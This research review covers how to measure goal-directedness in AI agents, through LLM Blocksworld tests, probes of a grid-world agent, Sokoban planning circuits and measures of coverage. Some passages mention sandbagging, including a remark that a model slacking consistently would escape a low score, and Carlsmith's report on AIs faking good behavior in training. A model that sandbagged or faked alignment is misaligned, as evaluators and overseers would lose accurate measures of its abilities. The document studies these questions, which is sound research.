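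Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 14 cm on average, the agent's towers average 17 cm, and perfect play would average 20 cm. The agent is poor at judging heights, and if it did its best it would average 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is then

$$\frac{17-14}{18-14} = 75\%$$

Measured against perfect play, the agent would get $(17-14)/(20-14) = 50\%$. This is lower than the 75% figure because it also counts against the agent the 2 cm that it could not have gained however hard it tried. Both figures count the 1 cm that was within its reach, but we can't tell from either why the agent missed it. It may have lacked effort, or it may also have wanted something else, such as finishing quickly.

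The score depends heavily on the estimate of what the agent could do. It would be 100% if we thought the agent's best was 17 cm, but 60% if we thought it was 19 cm. A score above 100% would mean we had underestimated the agent's abilities. For an agent with no relevant abilities, such as the stone that craves cheese in Rajcic and Søgaard, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the score is undefined.

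### Measuring blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks on it. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a block 10 cm tall, that is 1 cm. The average of four readings has half that error, and the instructions tell the model that repeated measurements help. There were four main tasks:

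- **Information Gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible, and state the answer.
- **Plan and Execute:** do the same, but actually build the towers, while 20% of actions turn into random ones and 20% of the environment's replies include a distracting piece of Wikipedia.
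- **Combined:** do the same without being told the heights.

The experimenters infer a model's abilities from subtasks that it does separately. For Information Gathering, the only subtask is to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then works out how tall a tower the model should be able to build:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from those the model made when estimating heights was its only job.
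3. Add the errors to the true heights to get the heights the model would have believed.
4. Pick the two blocks that seem tallest, and record how tall they really are together.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the average.

For example, suppose the blocks are 9.5, 8.5 and 8.0 cm tall and the errors drawn are −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3. The model's estimates would be 9.3, 8.1 and 8.3 cm, so it would pick the first and third blocks and build a tower of 17.5 cm instead of 18. In the other tasks, the simulation also uses the number of arrangements the model could come up with, its mistakes in comparing them, and its mistakes in building a tower it was told to build.

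The experiment covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of them fully used its abilities on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough that they may be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Which larger task it was made little difference. Taking fewer measurements would have been sensible if the models had still built the best towers, but most of them didn't.

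In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. It remarked that it should probably measure each block several times, but it didn't, and it built a suboptimal pair of towers. Based on those readings, the best arrangement is only 0.12 cm better than the next best, while readings for the taller blocks are typically off by about 1 cm.

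High ability did not guarantee a high goal-directedness score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower as a separate task, but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness was lower. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built as well during the larger task as they did separately.

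The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model, not just the task. Two other tests gave similar rankings. One counted how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling, though the Gemini models were out of order on this test. The other counted how many measurements a model took when estimating one block's height. Everitt and colleagues warn that a high count can come from deliberate measuring or from a loop in which the model repeats its last output, which happened especially with weaker models. To limit the effect of these loops, they ranked models by the median count instead of the mean.

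*GDM paper*, a forum post about the experiments, interprets the results more favorably to the models. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It concludes that the measure is close to its ceiling and can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also notes that the measure works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks from which overall performance can be calculated.

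### Is the shortfall really low effort?

The measure attributes any gap between performance on subtasks and on the whole task to a failure to use abilities, but combining the steps may itself be an ability that a model can lack. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the share of problems that a model failed as a whole even though it could solve each step separately. This share was no lower for the Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion, and it did not always fall to zero in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

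Everitt and colleagues considered this possibility and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the larger task, although all of them needed a hint in the instructions that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also took the Gemini models through each subtask in turn within a single conversation, and these models generally did better than when they did the larger task on their own. So the length of the conversation can't explain most of the shortfall. But the researchers also told the models what to do next at every step, and a model that can measure each block when told to may still be bad at deciding when it has measured enough.

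Long tasks can also amplify small mistakes. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, agents have limited ability to notice and undo early errors. The chance of completing a long task without an error may therefore fall faster than a constant error rate would predict. The Blocksworld simulation draws each error independently. If one error in the real task makes later errors more likely, the simulation will set the expected performance too high, and a model that is doing its best will look half-hearted.

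The opposite error is also possible, because the method assumes that a model needs less motivation for a short subtask than for a long task. If a model also puts little effort into the subtasks, it will seem less able than it is, and a model that slacked to the same degree everywhere could score 100%. *GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but a model that sandbagged consistently would not get a low score.

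Prompts provide some direct evidence about effort. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the experimenters told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The model's abilities were the same in both cases, so at least part of the difference must come from how it used them. But even with encouragement, it did not come close to what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully.

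In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model that a task was meaningless, or too difficult for its effort to matter, reliably produced shorter and worse answers. Offers of money, threats and appeals to purpose had uneven effects. The researchers had another language model judge the effort and quality of the answers, and they did not estimate what the models could do at their best. We also can't tell whether the models had less drive or reasonably took the prompt as permission not to try hard.

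More fundamentally, capability-conditioned goal-directedness measures pursuit of only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish on time, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. They compare this to animals, which always trade off their explicit goals against background goals such as saving energy. The score is the same whether the missing 25% in the tower example comes from pursuing a second objective or from carelessness, but it belongs in the denominator of coverage only in the first case.

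The newest of the eight models dates from February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for later models. The closest studies record how agents gather information but don't separately estimate their abilities. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5 mini spent many of its early actions scanning and measuring its surroundings, while Qwen3 did very little of this and proceeded by trial and error. We can't tell from the comparison whether Qwen3 was unwilling to measure or didn't realize that it should.

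*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) suggests that an agent can also explore badly while fully intending to explore. Reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their recorded reasoning, but how strongly a model expressed that intention had no correlation with two measures of how new its choices were, and only a weak one with a third. If we trust the stated reasons, these choices were attempts to explore, so they belong in both the numerator and the denominator even though they achieved little. Judging by results alone would wrongly treat them as half-hearted.

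### Right moves on the wrong map

False beliefs need a different kind of correction. If a mouse heads for the place where it last saw the cheese, we can score its moves against the maze as the mouse believes it to be. This belief-relative scoring requires evidence of the agent's beliefs besides its moves. Otherwise we can invent a belief to justify any move, which was the problem with Dennett's approach.

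Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B as an agent in grid worlds and tried to read its beliefs from inside the network. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from completely open to mazes without loops. The agent ran ten times on each grid, and an algorithm computed the best moves from every square. All of the agent's moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in the mazes. This pattern could come from an agent that wanted to reach the goal but had limited ability, or from one that followed the rule "step toward the goal", which is always right when nothing is in the way.

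The researchers had also planned to hide part of each grid. They dropped the idea because the agent kept retracing its steps and walking into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, did the same, and they couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

The errors probably did not come from a directional habit, because reflecting or rotating the grids made no significant difference. The smallest p-value for accuracy was 0.18, though, so a weak bias could have gone undetected.

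To decode the network's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues recorded its internal activity just before it began to reason about each move. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from this activity whether a given square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. They applied the probe to every square to produce what they call a cognitive map. About 75% of the squares on these maps were correct. The maps placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their real positions, even in the largest grids, but were vaguer about walls.

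The researchers then compared each move with the best moves on the decoded map as well as on the real grid. Recovery is the share of the moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the map:

| Obstacle density | Optimal on the real grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
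| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Recovery averaged 57.9% over the five grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the agent's failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If they are right, more than half of the agent's errors should count in the numerator as attempts to reach the goal.

The paper reports no chance rate for recovery, which makes the 57.9% hard to interpret. Some wrong moves will be right on the decoded map by luck. In an open area, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to a goal that lies diagonally from it, so many moves will count as right on a map with the goal in the wrong place, whatever the agent believed. In a maze without loops, only one direction is right at each square. Luck would therefore tend to produce higher recovery in open grids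 than in mazes, which matches the table. One way to estimate a chance rate would be to shift the decoded goal by the same distance in a random direction and count how many of the wrong moves become right.

The agent's moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map of its supposed beliefs. Overall, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map, with the map slightly ahead only at a density of 0.4. The reverse of recovery, the share of moves wrong on the map that were right on the real grid, ranged from 61.1% in the largest grids to 86.6% in the smallest. So the real grid accounts for the moves that don't fit the map at least as well as the map accounts for the moves that don't fit the real grid. The probe's mistakes are a likely reason, since the agent may know more about the grid than the probe can extract.

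Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing the map to one position for the agent and one for the goal discards the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, a larger share of moves was optimal on the decoded maps than on the real grid. But each additional candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal, so the share would rise even if the candidates were unrelated to the agent's beliefs. Comparing the share with a chance rate would help here too.

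Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Using activity recorded after the agent had reasoned, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. So this probe could extract some information about later moves from the network's activity, but not much.

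The researchers also tested whether changing the network's internal activity changes what the agent does. They inserted activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, while doing it in all layers at once always did. This shows that the activity as a whole determines the move, but not that the decoded map does.

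The share of moves counted as explained depends on the scoring rule. Of 100 typical moves, about 87 are optimal on the real grid, 82 or 83 are optimal on the decoded map, and about 95 are optimal on at least one of the two. Counting a move as explained if it is optimal on either is the hardest rule to justify, because it lets the researcher use the agent's beliefs only when they excuse a move.

Scoring an agent relative to its own beliefs can also hide low effort. When Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, it formed false beliefs about their heights. We could score whatever towers it built as a good attempt given those beliefs. But its beliefs were false because it didn't remeasure the blocks. To count this as half-hearted, we have to score the measuring as well as the building. The grid experiment avoids the issue because the agent sees everything.

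### The useless key

Other errors had a recognizable target, a key with no door to open. The agent picked up the key in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward it. Some of that 75% would be expected by chance, because about half of all directions bring an agent closer to a key that lies diagonally from it. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent usually took that route. The matched grid without the key could show how often the agent takes that route when no key is there, but Arghal and colleagues report only its success and accuracy on that grid.

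The agent seems to have gone for the key when this took no extra steps and usually ignored it otherwise. An agent would behave this way if it had a second, weak objective of collecting keys, which it pursued only when that took few or no extra steps, or if it associated keys with progress in games, as Arghal and colleagues conjecture, and this association decided its choice when two moves seemed about equally good.

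A third possibility is that the agent fetched the key because it falsely believed it needed the key to reach the goal. The instructions described the key as something that can unlock doors, explained how to pick it up and stated that the agent must have it before opening a door. An agent that read this and overlooked that there was no door might have made that mistake. Its moves toward the key would then count as explained by the known objective.

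A few changes to the experiment would help separate these readings. The researchers could remove every mention of doors from the instructions. If the agent then ignored the key, the instructions were probably responsible. The researchers could also replace the key with an unfamiliar symbol that the agent picks up in the same way, to remove any association with games. If the agent still collected the key without the mentions of doors but did not collect the symbol, a devaluation test could check whether it stopped collecting the key once the key had lost whatever value it had.

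Coverage barely depends on why the agent headed for the key. Of every 100 moves in the grid with the useless key, about 97 were optimal for reaching the goal, two were suboptimal and headed for the key, and one did neither. If collecting keys is an objective, the known objective explains 97 of the 99 goal-directed moves, or 98%. If the agent was acting on an association with keys or a mistaken belief that it needed one, coverage is 100%.

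## Can a network's internals settle which behavior is goal-directed?

It is hard to tell from an agent's moves alone why it headed for a useless key, but the computation behind them may show the reason. On a mechanistic definition, behavior is goal-directed when that computation represents an outcome and selects actions by their expected effect on it. Trips to the key would count if the network represented holding the key and chose its moves because they led to that. They wouldn't count if a key on the grid simply made steps toward it more likely. Psychologists have to infer this from a rat's lever presses, but researchers can record every number a neural network computes and change any of them to see what happens.

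*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post based on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sets a stricter condition. An agent is goal-directed only if we can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The post compares two programs that solve the same mazes, one with a good set of heuristics and the other with depth-first search, which follows a path to a dead end, backs up and tries another. Only the second has a search process that we could redirect to a different exit. The post conjectures that agents that behave as if they had goals will also have this internal structure if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough. It leaves open how much search a collection of heuristics can replace.

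### Learning to recognize goal-directed systems

Someone who doesn't know what a goal looks like inside a network could try to learn it from examples. In October 2024, Xu and Rivera proposed training a classifier to do this. They compared random policies with policies optimized for a random reward, and also used policies optimized for a sparse reward, which is zero or nearly zero except on a few transitions between states. They treat sparse rewards as simpler goals than dense ones and expect them to produce more far-sighted policies.

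For their toy experiments, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for a reward and assigned random policies to the rest. A simple classifier could use a few features to distinguish the optimized policies from the random ones. The optimized policies stayed in one state less often and passed through states with more exits. A neural network did no better. The method depended on the environments having a regular structure. When Xu and Rivera randomized the transitions, the optimal policies spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which left a classifier little to learn.

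Xu and Rivera ran a further check that suggested why their classifiers had failed to give the damaged taxi policies lower ratings. They swapped each action in those policies for its neighbor in the game's list of actions, so that south became north, for example. Taxis that had stood still before the swap also stood still after it. The ratings didn't change, so the classifiers were probably measuring something like how often a taxi stays put.

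The classifiers in these experiments read only the policy. In another experiment, Xu and Rivera looked inside a network, Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one version on math problems using its error on every token (a word or piece of a word), as a counterpart of dense reward, and another using its error on one random token per text, as a counterpart of sparse reward. A classifier that read the models' internal activity then rated models fine-tuned on a different set of math problems. It correctly ordered those that had learned from one token, ten tokens and all tokens. The classifier recognized a trace of the training method, but all of these models learned to predict the text of math solutions, and nothing suggests that any of them had more of a goal than the others.

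Rajcic and Søgaard object that a method like this relies on examples instead of a definition. Researchers collect common examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the classifier generalizes from them. Its results therefore depend on which examples they chose, and without an exact criterion for having a goal, nobody can check whether it generalizes correctly. In the Llama experiment, the researchers used sparse training as a stand-in for goal-directedness.

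To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier that had to identify which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement a goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. That seems too strong. The weights of separately trained networks needn't line up, so a classifier could fail on the weights even if each network's activity would reveal its task.

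Measuring coverage requires deciding whether each move is goal-directed, which even a perfect classifier of this kind couldn't do because it classifies whole networks. To classify individual moves, researchers have to study how a single network chooses what to do.

### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that plays the game very well. It learns from reward alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of what its moves do. An open 8 by 8 board with four boxes and four targets has about 24 trillion positions, and different arrangements of walls multiply that number, so the network can't have memorized a move for each. But it could have learned heuristics that generalize.

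In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside one of these networks. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions. This definition is close to the mechanistic definition of goal-directed behavior.

The researchers guessed that the network stored two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained probes to predict these from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for the square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Across a whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.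 In some levels, the decoded route was short at first, then changed to a longer one because the short one was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plan predicted its later moves more and more accurately.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for a direction at the square where the long route begins. The table compares how often the agent then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so after they added random patterns of similar size.

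| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent's walk | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers suppressed the short route at every step, so a skeptic could say they just kept the agent off those squares. But they marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest of it.

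Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network makes its plans. The network stores its plan in channels, each of which holds one number per square. High activity in a "push right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The plan develops roughly as follows:

1. Activity appears next to the boxes and targets.
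2. Connections between the channels extend it a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a blocked route and erases it, so that another route can emerge.
4. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

In one level, the researchers forced the activity near a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. This supports the idea that the network uses negative activity to reject bad plans. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks with different random starting weights.

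By the mechanistic definition, this network's box-pushing is goal-directed because the network represents the targets, works out routes to them and moves accordingly. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal.

Internal evidence can also change how we classify moves that look pointless. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. From the outside, this looks like the mouse's laps along the wall. The pacing serves the goal, and training rewarded it, but the network may pace without representing what the extra time will do for its plan. If so, the pacing is closer to a useful habit than to goal-directed behavior.

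### How much of the play depends on the plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold the plan. When they erased the information those channels carried from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels, which carry some information for move-selection heuristics, lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

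The 57.6% figure measures levels rather than moves, so it is not the share of behavior that comes from planning. If a level takes 50 moves, any mistake ruins it, and erasing the plan spoils 2% of the moves, the agent will solve only $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$ of the levels it used to solve. Many mistakes in Sokoban are reversible, so a spoiled move doesn't always lose the level, but spoiling a small share of the moves could still cause a large drop in levels solved.

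The researchers also tried to make the agent take a different move in 10,000 positions from ordinary play. Changing the channels for the planned paths of the boxes and the agent worked 88.1% of the time. This shows that the plan can control a move, but not that it determined the move the agent would otherwise have made. The highest success rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from changing channels that hold only the next action. A high success rate is weak evidence of a goal, because a network that ran entirely on habit would also need to store its next action somewhere, and changing that would work just as well.

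Bush and colleagues' experiments can't give us the share either, because they used levels designed to have two routes. A more direct way to measure it would be to take many positions from ordinary play, erase the plan in each, and count how often the next move changes. But a move that stays the same could still have come from the plan, if a heuristic would have produced it too.

### When goals and heuristics share a computation

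Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system stores its goal separately from its general machinery for pursuing goals, so changing the goal redirects the machinery. In a messily goal-directed system, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations activate, so it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. For example, a person may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar. Carlsmith sees the distinction as a spectrum and suspects that people fall somewhere in the middle.

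There are reasons to expect messy systems. Carlsmith argues that local heuristics work quickly and well in a limited range of environments. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in another market. Xu and Rivera suggest that some deep networks would struggle to carry out the long chains of reasoning that search requires, citing a finding by Veit and colleagues that these networks behave like collections of short paths that learn fairly independently. The DRC network has an advantage here because it runs its three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this repetition, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

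Carlsmith argues, in the other direction, that tasks that require flexibility favor explicit reasoning about consequences. People can often do a decent job of a task they have never seen before, and AI systems that match them will probably need a similar ability. He offers AlphaStar, a network that plays the strategy game StarCraft, as an intermediate case. It adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but is brittle in other ways.

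Even the Sokoban network mixes goals and heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in its plan channels doesn't reflect the length of a route, even though it was trained with a penalty for every step, which rewards finishing quickly. The network favors short routes because their forward and backward parts usually meet sooner, and the winning route suppresses the others. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network also tends to keep going straight until something blocks it, and when two routes are equally good, a built-in bias can decide between them.

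When the agent takes a short route to a target, the mechanistic definition counts reaching the target as a goal, but not saving steps. A researcher can't sort the agent's moves into goal-directed and heuristic ones, because the same moves depend on both the goal, which determines where the box ends up, and the heuristics, which help determine how it gets there.

A researcher could choose the denominator in a few ways. She could count every move that the plan influences, but this would credit the goal with choices that a bias made. She could count only the moves that change when she erases the plan, but this would leave out moves that a heuristic would have produced anyway. Or she could divide the credit for each move. If the goal narrowed four possible moves to two and the bias chose between them, each did one bit of selection and would get half the credit. The denominator would then be an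 amount of selection rather than a number of moves, and the known objective would cover all of the selection that the goal did.

Dividing moves this way requires a boundary between goals and everything else, and a very messy system may not have one. Carlsmith describes a man who cares about animals and takes a job on a factory farm so he can donate his wages to animal charities. He works more slowly than a colleague who enjoys the job, because he handles the animals gently and their suffering distracts him. A researcher who has identified "earn money for animal charities" as his objective might put the slow work down to low ability. But the compassion that slows him down also gave him the objective. If we count his gentleness as pursuit of a goal, the known objective doesn't explain it, and if we count it as a limitation, coverage is 100%. Looking inside him might show that compassion caused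 both the objective and the gentleness, but we would still have to decide how to classify the gentleness.

### The independence problem

A mechanistic denominator can still be circular because of the researcher's instruments, even though she doesn't define goal-directed behavior by the objectives she knows. Suppose she finds features inside a network that represent getting cheese, and uses the same features to mark which moves are goal-directed. If the network also seeks water but represents it in a way her method can't detect, the moves toward water will be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so coverage will be 100%.

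To see how much this matters, let $c$ be the true coverage. Suppose that her marker flags a fraction $a$ of the goal-directed moves that the known objectives explain, and a fraction $b$ of those that they don't. If it never flags a move that isn't goal-directed, she will measure

$$\text{measured coverage} = \frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)b}$$

Suppose that a network makes 60 moves toward cheese and 20 toward water, and she knows only about the cheese. The true coverage is 75%, and she will measure the following:

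| Moves toward cheese flagged | Moves toward water flagged | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A marker can miss half of all goal-directed moves and still give the right share explained by the known objectives, apart from chance variation, as long as it misses explained and unexplained moves equally often. A marker built from the known objectives is likely to miss unexplained moves more often, which would make the share too high.

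The Sokoban studies show several ways this could happen. Bush and colleagues decided in advance to look for facts about each square that matter for getting boxes to targets. If the network had also been avoiding some part of the board, the probes might have decoded its detours as parts of a plan to push boxes, with no sign of another objective.

Probes can also pick up the wrong features. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes of the Sokoban network gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. When they used the earlier probe for the agent's own movement to change the network, the agent made the intended move 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% when they changed the channels they had identified directly. A marker built on such a probe could flag moves that only resemble the usual pursuit of targets and miss moves that serve an unusual goal.

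Solving levels is the known objective, so judging channels by their effect on levels solved could miss those that serve a different objective. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and those 21 were among the 37 whose erasure lowered the share of levels solved by only 10.5%. If some of the 21 served a different objective, erasing them might change many moves without affecting how many levels the agent solves. Counting changed moves as well as solved levels would help detect this.

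The researcher can reduce the problem by using different kinds of evidence for the two parts of the fraction. She could identify objectives from the network's internals, and decide which of the agent's moves are goal-directed with a behavioral test, such as relocating or devaluing whatever the agent ends up at. The test wouldn't require her to know how the network represents water. She would still have to include water among the things she relocates or devalues, so she should choose those things before she looks at which objectives the internal evidence suggests.

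## How much does the definition change the coverage figure?

Even a researcher with perfect instruments has to choose a denominator for the coverage figure. An invented example shows how much that choice matters. An agent whose reasons we know completely makes 1,000 decisions in a maze without loops, so at each square exactly one of its four possible moves leads toward any given place. The researcher has identified one objective, getting cheese.

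| Decisions | What the agent is doing | Moves that match the cheese prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Going to the cheese, and to its new place when the researcher moves it | 400 |
| 200 | Going to the warm corner, and to another corner when that one is warm instead | 0 |
| 250 | Following a fixed turning routine, wherever the cheese and the warmth are | 150 |
| 50 | Going to where it wrongly believes the cheese to be | 0 |
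| 100 | Moving at random | 0 |

A real agent moving at random would sometimes step toward the cheese by luck. To keep the sums simple, suppose that these 100 moves never do, and that the warm corner predicts only the 200 moves in its own row. The researcher's coverage then depends on what she counts as goal-directed:

| Denominator | Explained by cheese | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 550 | 1,000 | 55% |
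| Decisions that cheese or the warm corner predicts | 550 | 750 | 73% |
| Decisions that adapt when the outcome moves | 400 | 600 | 67% |
| The same, plus decisions that follow a mistaken belief | 450 | 650 | 69% |
| Decisions that cheese predicts | 550 | 550 | 100% |

The agent is the same in every row, and we know why it made each move. It aimed 650 decisions at an outcome, 450 of them at cheese, so 69% is the best answer to how much of its goal-directed behavior the cheese explains. Someone without our table would have trouble choosing between 69% and 73%, but the 73% is close only by luck. That figure includes 150 moves of the turning routine, which happened to lead toward the cheese, and leaves out the 50 moves that followed a mistaken belief.

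The 55% is easy to reproduce, but it would not reach 100% even if the researcher knew everything the agent wanted, because some decisions are routine or noise, which no objective explains. If she also identified the warm corner, coverage of all decisions would rise only to 75%, or 80% if she gave credit for mistaken beliefs.

She also has to apply the same test to the numerator and the denominator. If she divides all 550 matches by the 600 adaptive decisions, she will report 92%, because the numerator still includes 150 routine moves that the denominator excludes. If she makes the opposite mistake and divides the 400 adaptive cheese moves by the 750 that either goal predicts, she will report 53%.

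Allowing for mistaken beliefs barely changes coverage here, because it adds 50 decisions to both the numerator and the denominator. If the agent had been wrong about the warm corner instead, those 50 decisions would be goal-directed but unexplained, and coverage would fall from 67% to 62%.

### The goals nobody lists

The 73% figure depends on someone having thought to include the warm corner as a candidate goal. If the researcher tests only cheese, the decisions that some candidate goal predicts are just the ones that cheese predicts, so coverage is 100%. This happens because her list of goals is too short. Her definition of the denominator isn't circular, since it counts decisions predicted by any goal on the list.

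A longer list lowers coverage. Suppose she adds goals until each of the four moves at every square serves at least one goal. Then every decision, including the random ones, is predicted by at least one goal, and coverage falls to 55%. So as the list grows, coverage of the same log can fall from 100% through 73% to 55%. A penalty on complex goals would slow the fall, but many simple goals, such as being in a particular part of the maze, would still be included.

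Testing for adaptation doesn't remove the problem. If the researcher moves only the cheese, the agent adapts in 400 decisions, and the 200 trips to the warm corner look as rigid as the turning routine, so coverage is 400 out of 400. To find the missing objective, she has to move the warmth as well, which she might think to do if she noticed that the agent kept ending up in the same corner from different starting points.

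The choice of definition can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent makes 300 adaptive moves toward cheese, 50 adaptive moves toward the warm corner and 650 routine moves, of which 100 happen to lead toward cheese. Cheese explains 40% of all the second agent's decisions, against 55% for the first agent, but 86% of its adaptive decisions, against 67% for the first. If two research groups each reported only one number, readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which agent was better understood.

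### A measure that needs no definition of a goal

Economists have a similar problem when they ask how much of people's behavior a theory explains. They have a solution that doesn't require deciding which behavior is goal-directed. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. To calculate it, we compare the model's errors with those of a naive guess and those of the best possible predictor:

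$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of naive guess} - \text{error of model}}{\text{error of naive guess} - \text{error of best predictor}}$$

In the maze, a random guess among four moves is wrong 75% of the time. The cheese prediction is right for 550 of the 1,000 decisions, so it is wrong 45% of the time. Suppose that the best predictor gets the moves toward cheese, the moves toward warmth and the turning routine right, and the other 150 decisions wrong. Its error is 15%, and the completeness of the cheese objective is

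$$\frac{75-45}{75-15} = 50\%$$

The best predictor can be a lookup table, which lists every situation and the most common response to it. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), used one to study how people value lotteries. It had 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who each gave the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries, half involving gains and half losses. The naive guess was the lottery's average payoff. Expected utility theory lets people value money unevenly but assumes they use the true probabilities, while cumulative prospect theory also lets them distort the probabilities.

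| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes only about a third of the naive guess's error, but that is nearly all that any theory could remove using only the prizes and probabilities. Most of the remaining error comes from students disagreeing about the same lottery. The random moves in the maze are similar, in that a researcher who can't predict them may not have missed anything.

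Completeness has an important advantage over the 73% figure because it shows when a pattern is left to explain. The lookup table predicts the trips to the warm corner even if no one has thought of warmth as a goal, so the researcher who knows only about cheese gets 50%, not 100%.

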